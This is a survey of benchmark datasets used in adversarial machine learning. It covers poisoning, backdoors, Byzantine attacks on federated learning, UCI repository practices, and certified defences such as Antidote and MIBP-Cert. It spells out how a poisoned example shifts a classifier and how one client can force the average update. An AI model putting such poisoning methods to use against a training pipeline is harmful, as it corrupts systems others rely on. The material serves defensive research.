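# Benchmark datasets in adversarial and poisoning research: Iris, MNIST, Spambase, CIFAR-10, Breast Cancer Wisconsin and the UCI repository

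## Attacks on training data and the need for shared test datasets

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers corrupt the examples a system learns from, while others disguise the inputs it receives after training. Researchers need data to measure how much harm these attacks do and whether defences stop them, and very often they use a few old public datasets: Iris (measurements of flowers), Spambase (word frequencies in emails), Breast Cancer Wisconsin (measurements of cells), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

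All five datasets are used for classification. Each example consists of features, which are numbers that describe it, and a label, which is the class it belongs to. For an email, one feature might be the percentage of its words that are "free", and the label would be "spam" or "legitimate". During training, a program adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels in the training set well. The developer then runs the model on a test set, which contains examples kept out of training. The share of test examples that the model classifies correctly is its accuracy, and the rest is its test error.

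A linear classifier is about the simplest model that does this job. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The score is w·x + b, where x stands for the features, w for the weights and b for a constant (the threshold with its sign reversed). A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and the points with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Training means choosing w and b to minimize the loss, a measure of error. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. This loss is zero for an example well inside its own side of the boundary, then rises linearly as the example moves toward the boundary and farther onto the wrong side. An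 attacker can exploit this because one distant example with a false label can add as much to the total loss as many ordinary examples.

### Poisoning, evasion and the threat model

A hypothetical spam filter counts the exclamation marks in an email and uses a simple threshold, set halfway between the averages of the two classes in its training data. Three legitimate emails contain 0, 1 and 2 exclamation marks, an average of 1. Three spam emails contain 7, 8 and 9, an average of 8. The threshold is therefore 4.5, and the filter classifies all six correctly. An attacker then adds one email to the training data, with 25 exclamation marks and the label "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to 7, the threshold moves to 7.5, and the spam email with 7 marks gets through.

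In a poisoning attack like this one, the attacker adds, removes or changes training data, or the updates computed from it, to make the trained model worse. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, here one email in seven, or 14%. Suya and colleagues divide by the clean data instead, which gives one in six, or 17%, but the two methods give nearly the same result at the 3% rate common in such experiments. They call an attack effective only if the error rises by more than the poisoning rate. The invented attack doesn't meet that standard, because it adds one error on the six clean emails, a rise that only equals the poisoning rate.

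A limit on what the attacker may insert can matter more than the poisoning rate. If the mail system refuses any email with more than 10 exclamation marks, the attacker's best option is to insert one with exactly 10. This raises the legitimate average to 3.25 and the threshold to about 5.6, but the filter still classifies every spam email correctly. The constraint set is the set of points that an attacker is allowed to insert. For images, it often follows from the format, because pixel values must lie between fixed limits such as 0 and 1.

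Poisoning attacks have different goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to increase errors on all inputs. Some papers call it indiscriminate, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify it as an "availability" attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for particular inputs, such as a fraudulent invoice the attacker plans to send. A backdoor makes the model err only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a spam filter might pass every email containing a certain odd phrase but sort the rest as before. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the later input. Untargeted poisoning is the easiest of the three to notice, since anyone monitoring the model's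 accuracy can see it fall.

An evasion attack requires no access to the training process. The attacker makes a small change to an input that causes the finished model to make a mistake, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. A spammer could evade the filter above by deleting exclamation marks until the number fell below 4.5. An attacker could fool an image classifier by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

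Poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires access to the training process, but it has happened. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on two systems, both of which kept learning from what strangers sent them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversations on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers ran several campaigns that sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter.

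An attack or a defence is hard to judge without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker in Suya and colleagues' work knows the clean training data, the loss function and the learning algorithm, and creates poisoned examples within the budget and the constraint set. The victim then trains on the clean and poisoned data together. An attacker with full knowledge is called white-box, and one who can do little more than query the model is called black-box. Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker, but testing against one is sensible because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less. Attackers also differ in what they can change. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. This is realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file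 and antivirus software labels it.

### One round of federated learning

So far one party has held all the data. In federated learning, many clients keep their data and send only model updates to a server that combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google with phones in mind. A round of their algorithm goes like this:

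1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, typically for several passes.
3. Each client sends the result back, and the data stay on the device.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

A client's contribution can also be written as an update, the difference between the model it returns and the model it received. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, in this case the mean. Researchers who simulate the process must also decide how to divide a dataset among the clients. They can draw every client's data from the same distribution (an i.i.d. split) or from different distributions (a non-i.i.d. split). The non-i.i.d. split is closer to the data on real phones, because people type different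 things and photograph different places.

The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. A client that may send any update, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client, a term from older research on computer networks with unreliable members. A single Byzantine client can ruin the mean of the updates. Suppose four clients with equal amounts of data each send an update to one parameter of the model. Three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fourth sends −43. The mean is −10, so the parameter moves ten times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

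An attacker who knows the other three updates can make the mean of all four equal any value U by sending 4U minus the sum of the other three. For U = −10, that is −40 − 3 = −43. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) gave a one-line proof of the general case, that a single Byzantine client can force any result it likes whenever the server uses a weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight. Real updates contain one number per parameter, and the same calculation works for each.

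Other aggregation rules reduce this effect. The median of the four numbers is 0.95, and as long as honest clients are in the majority, the median always lies between values that honest clients sent. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which also gives 0.95 here. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. With n clients, of which at most f are Byzantine, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest sum. If a fifth, honest client sends 1.3, the update 1.0 scores 0.02, the other honest ones score between 0.05 and 0.13, and −43 scores more than 3,800, so the server adopts 1.0. Krum must count only near neighbours because, if the score included the distances to all updates, several Byzantine clients could send remote values that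 shift the centre of the group, and the server would select an update that another Byzantine client placed at that false centre.

An attacker on federated learning may control only the data on some clients and let them train as usual, or may rewrite the updates that clients send. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, treat the attacker who rewrites updates as much stronger. The poisoning rate here usually means the share of clients that the attacker controls.

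### Defences that survived testing and defences with a proof

Most defences are justified by experiments in which accuracy stays high under known attacks. These experiments do not show that a defence will withstand new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences, in each case with attacks tailored to the defence. Researchers are now expected to test defences against such adaptive attacks, but a defence that passes may still fail against a better attack.

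A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no attack within a stated limit changes a given prediction. One family of certified defences uses voting. The defender splits the training emails into, say, 11 separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each email without regard to the others, then trains a model on each part and lets the 11 models vote. An inserted email can reach only one part and so can change only one vote. If 8 models call a message spam and 3 call it legitimate, two inserted emails can at worst make the vote 6 to 5, and the message is still classified as spam. This holds whatever the inserted emails contain. A third might change the result, so the certificate for this message covers two. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that are classified correctly and proven to stay so under every permitted attack. Certification tends to have a drawback, which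 here is that each model learns from only an eleventh of the data.

Krum also has a proof, but it concerns the direction of the update rather than any single prediction. On average, the chosen update points roughly the way honest training would. This result assumes that n is greater than 2f + 2, that the honest clients draw from the same distribution and that their updates do not vary too widely. Vassilev and colleagues note that determined attackers can get around aggregation rules of this kind by accounting for the rule when they calculate their attack. Those attacks do not refute the theorem, because they work either where its assumptions fail or within the deviation from honest training that it allows.

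A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage to a model, and a certificate gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are far apart, nobody knows how vulnerable the model is.

### Why researchers share datasets

Either kind of evidence requires many training runs. Testing every combination of ten poisoning rates and five defences, with five repetitions each, takes 250 runs, and some attacks retrain the model many times while searching for the most harmful examples. Small datasets make this practical. McMahan and colleagues chose modest-sized datasets for their first experiments for this reason, and trained over 2,000 models on them. An experimenter also needs correct labels for the test examples and a clean version of the training set to show that an attack raised the error from, say, 2% to 6%, and the operator of a live system may have neither.

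Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to using real data. McMahan and colleagues point out that the text people type on their phones includes passwords and private messages, and federated learning exists largely so that nobody has to collect it. A public dataset avoids this problem. Spambase, for example, has a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it if they give credit. Public datasets are also convenient. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend their digits to people who want to try methods on real-world data with minimal effort on preparation.

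A shared test set makes small differences between models easier to detect. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, calculate that an error rate of 1% on 10,000 test images has a margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, so two models tested on different images would have to differ by about 0.4 points before their margins separated. If both are tested on the same images, researchers can count only the cases where the models disagree. If one model then makes all the errors of the other and four more, a difference of 0.04 points, it can be called worse with 95% confidence. Researchers also hold other settings constant. Suya and colleagues poison at 3% because earlier papers did, and Khan and colleagues give their attacker 20% of the clients so that their results can be compared with previous ones. Critics of such conventions doubt how much small benchmarks reveal about deployed systems.

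The table below compares the five collections. Three come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine, and their figures are taken from its *Iris*, *Spambase* (1999), *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) and *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) pages. Breast Cancer Wisconsin has two rows because two different datasets share the name. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the make-up of CIFAR-10, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry gives its year. For the image datasets, each pixel value counts as a feature, so a colour pixel counts as three.

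| Dataset | Year | Examples | Features | Classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1936 | 150 | 4 | 3 | Flower measurements in an article by Fisher |
| Spambase | 1999 (donated) | 4,601 | 57 | 2 | Spam, work and personal emails gathered at Hewlett-Packard |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) | 1992 (donated) | 699 | 9 | 2 | Clinical cases of Dr William Wolberg |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) | 1995 (donated) | 569 | 30 | 2 | Digitised images of cells from breast masses |
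| MNIST | 1994 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 784 (28 × 28) | 10 | Digits by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, from NIST collections |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 3,072 (32 × 32 × 3) | 10 | Labelled subset of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection |

The same poisoning rate therefore allows an attacker to add very different numbers of examples to different datasets. At a rate of 3%, an attacker can add four flowers to Iris, 138 emails to Spambase, 1,500 photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set or 1,800 digits to the MNIST training set.

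## The UCI Machine Learning Repository

David Aha set up the UCI archive in 1987, when he was a doctoral student at Irvine. The archive, which is the source of Iris, Spambase and Breast Cancer Wisconsin, began as a file server open to anyone. Aha recalled in UC Irvine's *UCI Machine Learning Repository to Receive $1.8 Million Upgrade* (2019) that he wanted a place where researchers could share datasets and their descriptions. He began with a few datasets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waited to publicize the archive until he had at least 25. In his *Summary and List of Correspondents*, Aha wrote that the archive was for researchers who wanted to compare their own algorithms with results in the literature. Much of the later criticism is about how hard such comparisons turned out to be.

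Aha (1990) listed 48 databases in the UCI Machine Learning Repository in March 1990, totaling less than 6 megabytes. The repository had more than 100 datasets by 1997 and 469 by 2019, and it now has 690. Its home page lists Iris first among the popular datasets. By UC Irvine's count, researchers cited the repository more than 38,000 times between 1998 and 2019, and users downloaded datasets about two million times in 2018.

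Faculty and doctoral students have kept the repository running. Its *About* page lists 14 past librarians, starting with Aha, and two current ones, Coen Adler and Saatvik Kher. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave professors Sameer Singh and Padhraic Smyth and their colleague Philip Papadopoulos $1.8 million to rebuild the archive, and the present website dates from 2023. The documentation is uneven, perhaps partly because there are only two librarians for 690 datasets.

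### What an entry contains

The Spambase entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository is typical. It starts with the number of examples and features, the subject area and the task. It then has a description of the data, a list of variables, the files, a licence and a citation with a DOI, a permanent identifier also used for journal articles. A few lines of Python load the features and the labels separately. According to the entry's summary, Spambase has missing values, but the first ten variables in the list are all marked as having none.

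Poisoning papers also use three other UCI datasets. One is Adult, which Suya and colleagues found hard to poison. It describes people from the 1994 US census. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) entry lists 48,842 people with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The repository also lists the same data as *Census Income* (1996), with the same size and donation date.

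The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mammographic Mass* dataset (2007) has 961 cases of breast masses seen on X-rays. The five features are the patient's age, an overall assessment on a standard scale, and the shape, margin and density of the mass. The label is benign for 516 cases and malignant for 445.

KDD Cup 1999 comes from a competition to build a network intrusion detector. Engineers at Lincoln Labs simulated a US Air Force network, attacked it repeatedly and recorded nine weeks of traffic. According to the description on OpenML, another public data repository, seven weeks became about five million training records and the other two about two million test records. Each record describes one connection, which is either normal or an attack. The UCI entry, *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1998), lists the size as 4,000,000, leaves the number of features blank and does not name the first ten variables.

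### Missing splits, versions and sources

KDD Cup 1999 has a fixed division into training and test data, but Spambase comes as a single file, so each researcher decides which emails to train on and which to test on. On a small dataset, this split can affect the results more than the choice of model.

Suppose two teams build equally good models of Iris, and six of its 150 flowers look so much like the wrong species that both models always misclassify them. Each team tests its model on 50 flowers picked at random. If the first team's test set contains none of the six, which happens about one time in 12, that team reports an accuracy of 100%. If the second team's contains at least four, which happens about one time in ten, that team reports 92% or lower. A reader of the two papers would conclude that the first team had the better model.

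A poisoning experiment has the same problem, because an attack that adds a few points of error can be hard to tell from an unlucky split. Repeating the experiment over many splits helps. The split also determines how many examples an attacker can add at a given poisoning rate. At 3%, an attacker on Spambase can add 92 emails if the victim trains on two-thirds of the data, and 124 if the victim trains on nine-tenths.

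In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) collected the accuracies that other researchers had reported on common datasets, but concluded that he could not compare them in detail because the experimental conditions differed. Salzberg (1997) noted in *On Comparing Classifiers* that Holte had found as many as 75 different accuracy figures for some datasets.

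A train-test split without a clear explanation can do more harm than no split. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened with BUPA Liver Disorders, a table of blood tests and drinking habits. Its creators added a last column to mark each row as training or test data. The intended task was to predict how much a person drank, but many highly cited papers mistakenly used the last column as the label, so their models were trained to predict whether a patient was in the training or test set.

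Copies of the same dataset can also differ. Adult originally had separate training and test sets. Of three OpenML copies credited to Kohavi and Becker, one merges the two sets, another, *adult-census* (2014), has only 32,561 of the 48,842 people, and a third gives ranges in place of some of the numbers. Two papers that report results on "Adult" may therefore have used different data. Versions of Iris that differ in a few flowers also circulated for years. Even researchers who start from the same file can end up with different data after cleaning it. For example, dropping every incomplete row from Mammographic Mass leaves 830 of the 961 cases, according to SCI2S's *Mammographic Mass data set* page.

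The origin of the data is sometimes as unclear as the version. Aha's 1990 list includes a metallurgy dataset from an "unknown source" and two thyroid datasets that Ross Quinlan, who supplied them, believed to be corrupted. Holte found no published account of how five of his 16 datasets were made. Documentation can also be wrong. Longjohn and colleagues report that the descriptions of eight variables in the 1994 German Credit dataset are incorrect or have their codes mixed up. Anyone who relies on the housing codes will mistake tenants for homeowners, and homeowners for people who live rent-free. Ulrike Groemping traced the correct codes and donated a repaired version in 2019. The wrong descriptions do not affect a classifier's accuracy, since the numbers in the file stay the same, but they make any conclusion about which customers a model's predictions favour, or which changes to an application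 a real attacker could make, unreliable.

### Easy datasets and repeated tuning

Even a perfectly documented benchmark can be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Holte tested this with a program called 1R, which classifies by a single feature. It builds one rule for each feature, for instance by dividing petal widths into ranges and assigning a species to each, and keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. He compared it with C4, a leading program of the time, which builds decision trees that can check many features in turn. He used 16 datasets, 14 of them straight from the UCI archive, trained on a random two-thirds of each, and averaged the results over 25 splits.

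| Dataset | 1R accuracy (%) | C4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Congressional votes | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Hypothyroid | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Most of that gap came from the soybean and chess data, and on the other 14 datasets it averaged 3.1 points. On the Ljubljana cancer data, which are separate from the Wisconsin datasets, C4 barely beat the 70.3% accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

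*In Defense of C4.5* replies that the small difference is still significant. The hypothyroid row supports this, since 1R makes about three times as many errors there despite a gap of only 1.9 points. Holte judged that at least nine of the 16 datasets represented real problems, though not the hard ones. He thought only the soybean and chess data, on which 1R did worst, had probably been engineered to make learning easy.

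His result matters for defences against poisoning, which often discard or limit information. A defence that left a model with only one of the four Iris measurements might barely reduce its accuracy. Tests on Iris alone would therefore not reveal that the same loss of information would ruin a chess classifier.

Four years later Salzberg criticized the way researchers used the archive. He described a study that compared 14 variants of learning algorithms with a standard one on 11 datasets, which makes 154 tests. The study counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 154 tests, chance alone should produce 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 "significant" results. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^154, or 99.96%. To reduce that probability to 5%, each test would need a threshold of about 0.03%.

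Separate teams can produce the same effect without anyone making a mistake. If 100 teams compare two equally good algorithms, about five will find a significant difference. Those five publish, and the rest move on. In medicine, other researchers could check the result by repeating the study on new patients, but rerunning the same program on a fixed dataset only gives the same answer.

Salzberg's other main complaint was repeated tuning. A researcher who tries ten settings and reports the best has run ten experiments, and an algorithm borrowed from an earlier paper may already have been tuned many times on the same public data. His remedy was to set aside part of the training data for tuning and leave the test data alone until every choice was final. In a survey he cites, only three of 43 neural network papers in leading journals used separate data for tuning. The same argument applies to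 defences. Someone who tries ten thresholds for an outlier filter on Spambase and reports the one that worked best on the test emails has overstated how well the filter works.

Salzberg still wanted to keep the archive, because it let researchers check published results and quickly test whether a new idea was plausible. But he objected to drawing general claims from results on a collection of UCI datasets, since they apply only to that collection unless someone shows that it represents a wider range of problems.

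### Recent evidence and the maintainers' reforms

A new method looks better than it is when it is tuned too much or its competitors are tuned too little. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, showed this on TabZilla, a benchmark of 36 tables from OpenML. Its makers had tried at most 30 settings for each model and chosen among them with a single validation set, a part of the data reserved for that choice. Tschalzev and colleagues tried 100 settings and used five-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains five times and each fifth of the data serves once as the validation set. With this change, a simple neural network beat all 18 of the original models. Its average rank was 2.1, compared with 10.8 for the benchmark's own simple network. Part of the gain probably arises because the procedure also averages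 the predictions of the five trained networks. Several later papers had compared their new methods only with TabZilla's published numbers, so those methods could have come out ahead through a better procedure alone.

In another popular benchmark, Tschalzev and colleagues found three datasets, beyond those already known, with columns that revealed the label. Such leaks raised the accuracy of every model and often changed the models' ranking. The researchers therefore advise being suspicious whenever all models score close to perfect. Their evidence comes mainly from OpenML, but many researchers get UCI tables there, as the copies of Adult show. For poisoning research, their results suggest that the victim model also needs careful tuning, since an attack on a badly trained model may look stronger than it is.

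They propose a default task for each dataset. Each task would specify the target, preparation steps, train and test split, tuning procedure and measure of accuracy, and would include the score of a strong existing method. Researchers could still depart from the default, but they would have a common point of reference.

The UCI maintainers had already accepted much of this criticism. Longjohn and colleagues all work at Irvine, and Longjohn and Kelly are former librarians of the archive. They argue that dataset creators and users have too little reason to fix the problems, so repositories should step in. They want a new version number whenever a file changes, recommended splits, a named contact for questions, a review before release and a public notice when a dataset is withdrawn. They also suggest "living" datasets to which the creators keep adding examples. These would provide the fresh data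 Salzberg found missing, although scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable. The main obstacle is labour, because a small staff cannot judge all the data a general archive receives from fields as different as medicine, banking and botany. They therefore propose using volunteer reviewers, as academic journals do.

The archive has adopted some of these ideas. Its *Donation Policy* requires donors to have permission to publish the data and to remove anything that identifies individuals, and every accepted dataset gets a DOI and a standard licence. Variable lists now mark which column is the target, which should prevent another mistake like the one with BUPA. Longjohn and colleagues want researchers to discover neglected datasets, but the archive's *Linking Policy* allows links only to outside datasets that are already widely known. Old entries have improved less than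 the rules for new ones. Spambase, for example, now has a DOI but still has no recommended split or version number.

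## Iris: 150 flowers used to compute exact guarantees

The botanist Edgar Anderson collected the Iris data to study how three related species vary. He measured 50 flowers each of *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*, recording the length and width in centimetres of a petal and a sepal (one of the outer parts that enclose the bud). He picked the flowers of two of the species on one day in a single pasture on the Gaspé Peninsula in Quebec. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the table in 1936 to demonstrate linear discriminant analysis, his method for finding the weighted sum of measurements that best separates known groups. Botanists didn't need the method to identify these species, which they could already tell apart in the field. Fisher also used the measurements to test Anderson's idea that *versicolor* descends from a cross between the other two species, which genetic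 evidence has since supported.

*Setosa* petals are 1.0 to 1.9 cm long and those of the other two species are at least 3.0 cm, so any threshold in between separates *setosa* without error. The petal lengths of *versicolor* (3.0 to 5.1 cm) and *virginica* (4.5 to 6.9 cm) overlap, and no linear classifier separates these two species perfectly, even with all four measurements. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the task as "exceedingly simple".

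### Copying errors and an objection to the journal

Bezdek, Keller and colleagues (1999) estimated in *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?* that perhaps a thousand papers had used Iris. Not all of them used the same numbers. Flower 90, a *versicolor*, has a petal length of 4 cm in Fisher's table and 5 cm in a 1978 textbook. Some papers multiplied every value by ten and still called the result Iris. When Bezdek and colleagues downloaded the UCI file in September 1998, they found errors in two rows. Flower 35 had a petal width of 0.1 cm instead of 0.2. Flower 38 had a sepal width of 3.1 cm instead of 3.6 and a petal length of 1.5 cm instead of 1.4. They trusted that the archive would correct the file, but its entry still only lists the errors in a note.

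The UCI errors in flowers 35 and 38 hardly affect accuracy, since both are *setosa* and still have very short petals. But the errors make both flowers identical to flower 10, so a random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. The error in flower 90 is worse because it places a *versicolor* among the *virginica* flowers. If a model misclassifies it in a test set of 30, accuracy drops by 3.3 percentage points. Copying errors also matter for mathematical guarantees, because a proof about one version of Iris may not hold for another.

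Horst, Hill and Gorman (2022), in *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package*, object to Iris partly because they believe its publication in Fisher's *Annals of Eugenics* paper ties it to eugenics research. They also consider it stale for teaching, with poor documentation, unfamiliar variables such as sepal width, groups of exactly equal size and no missing values. They offer measurements of three penguin species instead. The penguin data would probably suit poisoning research just as well, but the older results use Iris.

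### The number of attacks a proof must cover

Poisoning researchers still use Iris mainly because it is small. To prove that no attack works, they have to account for every training set the attacker could produce, and that number grows very quickly with the size of the data.

Suppose a model learns to distinguish two species from 80 flowers, and an attacker can swap the labels of any four. There are 1,581,580 ways to choose the four. A computer that trains 1,000 small models per second could try them all in 26 minutes, and if none of the models misclassified a certain test flower, that would prove the attacker can't cause an error on that flower. Swapping eight labels gives about 29 billion cases, which would take 11 months. Choosing four of the 60,000 training images in MNIST gives about 540 quadrillion cases, which would take 17 million years at the same speed.

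An attacker who can also change the measurements has far more options, too many to try one by one even on Iris. Researchers have developed ways to analyse many training sets at once. Unlike the voting defence described earlier, the three methods below don't change the model; they calculate how much an attacker could influence it.

### Antidote: sets of training sets in a decision tree

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, presented Antidote, which they described as the first tool that can prove a learning algorithm robust to poisoning. A decision tree classifies a flower through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its petals are at most 2.45 cm long. The tree's depth is the maximum number of questions. Each path ends in a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common species among the training flowers with the same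 answers. During training, the algorithm picks the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, as measured by Gini impurity. This is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is each class's share of the group. The impurity is 0 for a group with one species and 0.5 for an even mixture of two.

Antidote assumes that an attacker may have contributed up to n of the examples in the training set, but that nobody knows which. The clean data are then whatever remains after removing the right examples. To prove that the attacker has not changed a prediction, Antidote must show that the prediction stays the same whichever n or fewer examples the developer removes. It does this in four steps:

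1. It starts with the full training set and the number n, which together represent every set that remains after removing up to n examples.
2. For each possible question, it calculates the lowest and highest score that any of these sets could give, and keeps every question that might be the best.
3. It follows only the answers that fit the test flower and keeps the training examples that share them.
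4. At the leaf, it calculates the lowest and highest possible share of each class. If the lowest share of one class is above the highest share of every other, the prediction is proven.

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 black and white points on a line, up to two of which may be malicious. The best question sends seven white points and two black ones to the left. Checking every case would take 92 trees, because there are 78 ways to remove two points, 13 to remove one and one to remove none. Antidote uses a single calculation instead. White points make up 7/9 of the left side, and removing two points can lower that share to 5/7 at worst, so white is always the majority there.

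A proof from Antidote is always valid, but a failure to find one doesn't mean an attack exists. When several questions might be the best, the simpler version merges the groups they lead to, and the merged group represents many training sets that could never occur. In one example, a group of nine points with at most one missing becomes a group of nine with up to five missing. A second version keeps the groups separate. On black-and-white images of ones and sevens from MNIST, with trees of depth 3 and 64 suspect images, it proved 52 of 100 predictions robust, compared with 15 for the simpler version, but it took 32 seconds per image instead of 0.7 and used 11 times as much memory.

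The table shows the trees' accuracy and the average time the more precise version needed at depth 3 when 0.5% of the training data (one flower for Iris) were suspect.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy at depth 1 (%) | Accuracy at depth 4 (%) | Time per test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 20.0 | 90.0 | 0.1 s |
| Mammographic Mass | 664 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 0.2 s |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) | 456 | 91.2 | 94.7 | 26 s |
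| MNIST ones and sevens, black and white | 13,007 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 32 s |
| MNIST ones and sevens, greyscale | 13,007 | 95.6 | 98.7 | Over an hour, even at 0.05% |

The 20% accuracy on Iris at depth 1 comes from a tie. With only one question, the tree separates *setosa* from the rest and leaves equal numbers of *versicolor* and *virginica* in the other leaf. Removing one training flower from that leaf decides the prediction for every test flower that reaches it, so Antidote can prove very little. An accuracy of 20% means six of the 30 test flowers were classified correctly, fewer than with random guessing. This would fit a test set with six *setosa* flowers, if the tool counted the other 24 as errors because of the tie. A second question breaks the tie and raises the accuracy to 90%. The fragility at depth 1 therefore shows that a one-question tree is a bad model for three species, but it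 is little evidence of how easily an attacker could poison a sensible model.

Antidote's most impressive results come from the larger datasets. With greyscale digits and trees of depth 2, it proved that an attacker who had contributed up to 64 images, about 0.5% of the training set, could not have changed 38 of 100 predictions. Each proof took about 800 seconds and covered more than 10^174 possible training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved that even 192 malicious images could not have changed the prediction. The other 62 predictions remained unproven at 64 images, and nobody knows how many of them an attacker could have changed. Running time also increases with tree depth, and on the black-and-white digits the average rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4.

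### MIBP-Cert: a range for every weight

A neural network is harder to analyse than a tree because every training example affects every weight. The networks in this research alternate linear steps, like those of a linear classifier, with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training repeatedly subtracts from each weight a fixed fraction of its gradient, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases. If an attacker alters the data, the gradient changes, and so do all later updates.

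One way to deal with this is to keep a range for each weight that includes every value an attacker could cause. FullCert, an earlier method by the researchers who developed MIBP-Cert, calculates these ranges with interval arithmetic, which treats each number in a formula as if it could vary independently, so the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose a weight lies between 1 and 2 and an update halves it, so the new weight must lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic calculates the update by subtracting the range 0.5 to 1 from the range 1 to 2, and gets 0 to 1.5 because it ignores the fact that both ranges depend on the same weight. The calculated range is 50% wider than the original, although the true range is only half as wide. Over many updates, the ranges can grow until they give no useful information about the model.

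In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) avoid this by calculating each update exactly. They write the altered data, the network's output, the loss, the gradient and the new weights as one set of equations and inequalities. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then finds the lowest and highest value of each weight that satisfies them, which means solving two optimization problems per weight for every update. These problems are mixed-integer bilinear programs. The integers are yes-or-no variables that record whether each ReLU is at zero, and "bilinear" refers to products of two unknowns, such as an altered measurement and an uncertain weight.

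The researchers could in principle write the whole training run this way, but the problem would be too large. Instead, they keep only the range of each weight after an update and start the next update from those ranges. This discards information about which combinations of weights can occur together, so the final ranges are still wider than necessary. A prediction is certified if the same class has the highest score for every combination of weights within the ranges.

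The attacker can shift every measurement of every training flower by up to a fixed radius but cannot change labels. The radius is in standard deviations, which measure how much a feature typically varies. Lorenz and colleagues tested a two-layer network on 25 Iris flowers and on 100 cases from Breast Cancer Wisconsin.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy, FullCert (%) | Certified accuracy, MIBP-Cert (%) |
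|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88 | 100 |
| | 0.2 | 76 | 92 |
| | 0.3 | 20 | 40 |
| Iris, three species | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| | 0.01 | 68 | 72 |
| | 0.02 | 64 | 68 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| | 0.001 | 83 | 94 |
| | 0.01 | 38 | 51 |

With 25 test flowers, each flower counts for four percentage points. On all three species, MIBP-Cert leads by one flower at either radius, which is too little to rank the methods. On two species it leads by three flowers at radius 0.1, four at 0.2 and five at 0.3, and it also leads on the cancer data. But some of the certified accuracies are too low to be useful. A program that ignored its training data and always gave the same answer would be immune to this attacker and would still get about half the cases right on two classes of equal size. That is more than the 40% certified on Iris at radius 0.3, and about the same as the 51%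 on the cancer data. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the steep fall on the cancer data to its 30 features, which give the attacker more to change.

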